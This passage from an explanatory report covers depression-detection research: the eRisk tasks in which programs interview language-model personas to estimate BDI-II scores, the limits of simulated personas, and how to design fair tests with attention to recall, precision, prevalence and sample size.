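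Asking questions could reveal symptoms that someone never posts about. In another eRisk task, programs interview personas, which are language models instructed or trained to imitate someone with a given level of depression. Each program estimates the persona's BDI-II score, from 0 to 63, and names up to four main symptoms. The table shows the entry with the smallest average error each year.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
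|---|---|---|
| Personas | 12 | 20 |
| Average error in BDI-II score | 4.4 points | 4.7 points |
| Correct severity category | 58% | 55% |
| Main symptoms identified | 29% | 30% |

The programs estimated overall severity fairly well but usually couldn't identify the symptoms behind it. They also made some large errors. *DS@GT ARC* describes a persona whose actual score was 6, in the minimal range, but two versions of the team's system gave it 28 and 20. The team attributes such errors to personas that deflect questions. Another persona denied being hard on itself in one interview and said the opposite in the next. To reduce the effect of such contradictions, *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* used 10 to 20 interviews with each persona, which would be impractical with a patient.

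Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain in *TalkDep* how they built the 12 personas for 2025. Three clinical psychologists helped design the profiles, and two others later rated the results. The ratings averaged 4.4 out of 5 for fluency but only 3.6 for seeming human.

A persona shows only the signs of depression that its makers told the model to express. Wang and colleagues based the personas' style on published research, including the finding that depressed people use more past-tense verbs. A program that looks for past-tense verbs may therefore succeed because the designers put them there. Simulation also can't show whether a real person would agree to the interview, or what they would hide during it for fear of losing a job. Nine of the 12 personas had at least mild depression, which left few chances to measure false alarms.

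The 2026 competition rules didn't allow programs to ask directly about depression, which makes the task harder. A real service with a willing participant could offer the PHQ-9 instead.

### Tests that would reveal the errors

Better tests won't correct a classifier, but they would show which remedies work. Take an invented group of 1,000 people, 50 of them depressed according to a clinical interview:

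| Group | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, mentions depression online | 20 | 18 |
| Depressed, never mentions it | 30 | 6 |
| Not depressed, mentions depression online | 100 | 50 |
| Not depressed, never mentions it | 850 | 17 |

The classifier finds 24 of the 50 depressed people and raises 67 false alarms, so its recall is 48%, its precision 26% and its F1 0.34. A researcher who tested it on equal numbers of people from only the top and bottom rows would report an F1 of 0.94. Many published tests use a similar design. In the eRisk data that Kara and colleagues used for training, for example, the words most typical of controls included "binance", "wallet" and "cryptocurrency".

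A fair test needs labels from interviews or questionnaires, not just users' stated diagnoses, even if clinicians have checked them. The controls should include campaigners, worried relatives, bereaved people and those who have recovered from depression. Researchers rarely collect suitable data. Bucur and colleagues found that researchers had collected and annotated new data for only 59 of 310 papers published between 2019 and 2024.

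Studies should also report results separately for people who mention depression and people who don't, because an overall score can improve while the misses that matter most increase. This happened when Shao and colleagues used preference tuning on a language model. Studies of single posts should likewise separate posts with depression words from posts without them.

Developers should estimate precision using the rate of depression where the classifier will run. About 11% of users in the 2025 eRisk test were depressed. If only 5% were, the winning system's precision would fall from 77% to about 58%, even if its error rates stayed the same.

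Such a test is expensive but feasible. To measure a recall of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 62 depressed people. To measure it separately for those who do and don't mention depression, they need 62 of each, or 124 in total. At a prevalence of 5%, that means assessing about 2,500 randomly chosen people, and more if either group is scarce. Researchers could spend less by recruiting extra depressed people, for example through clinics, and weighting the results to match the real prevalence. But clinics can supply only people who have sought help, so researchers would still need to screen the general population to find those who haven't.
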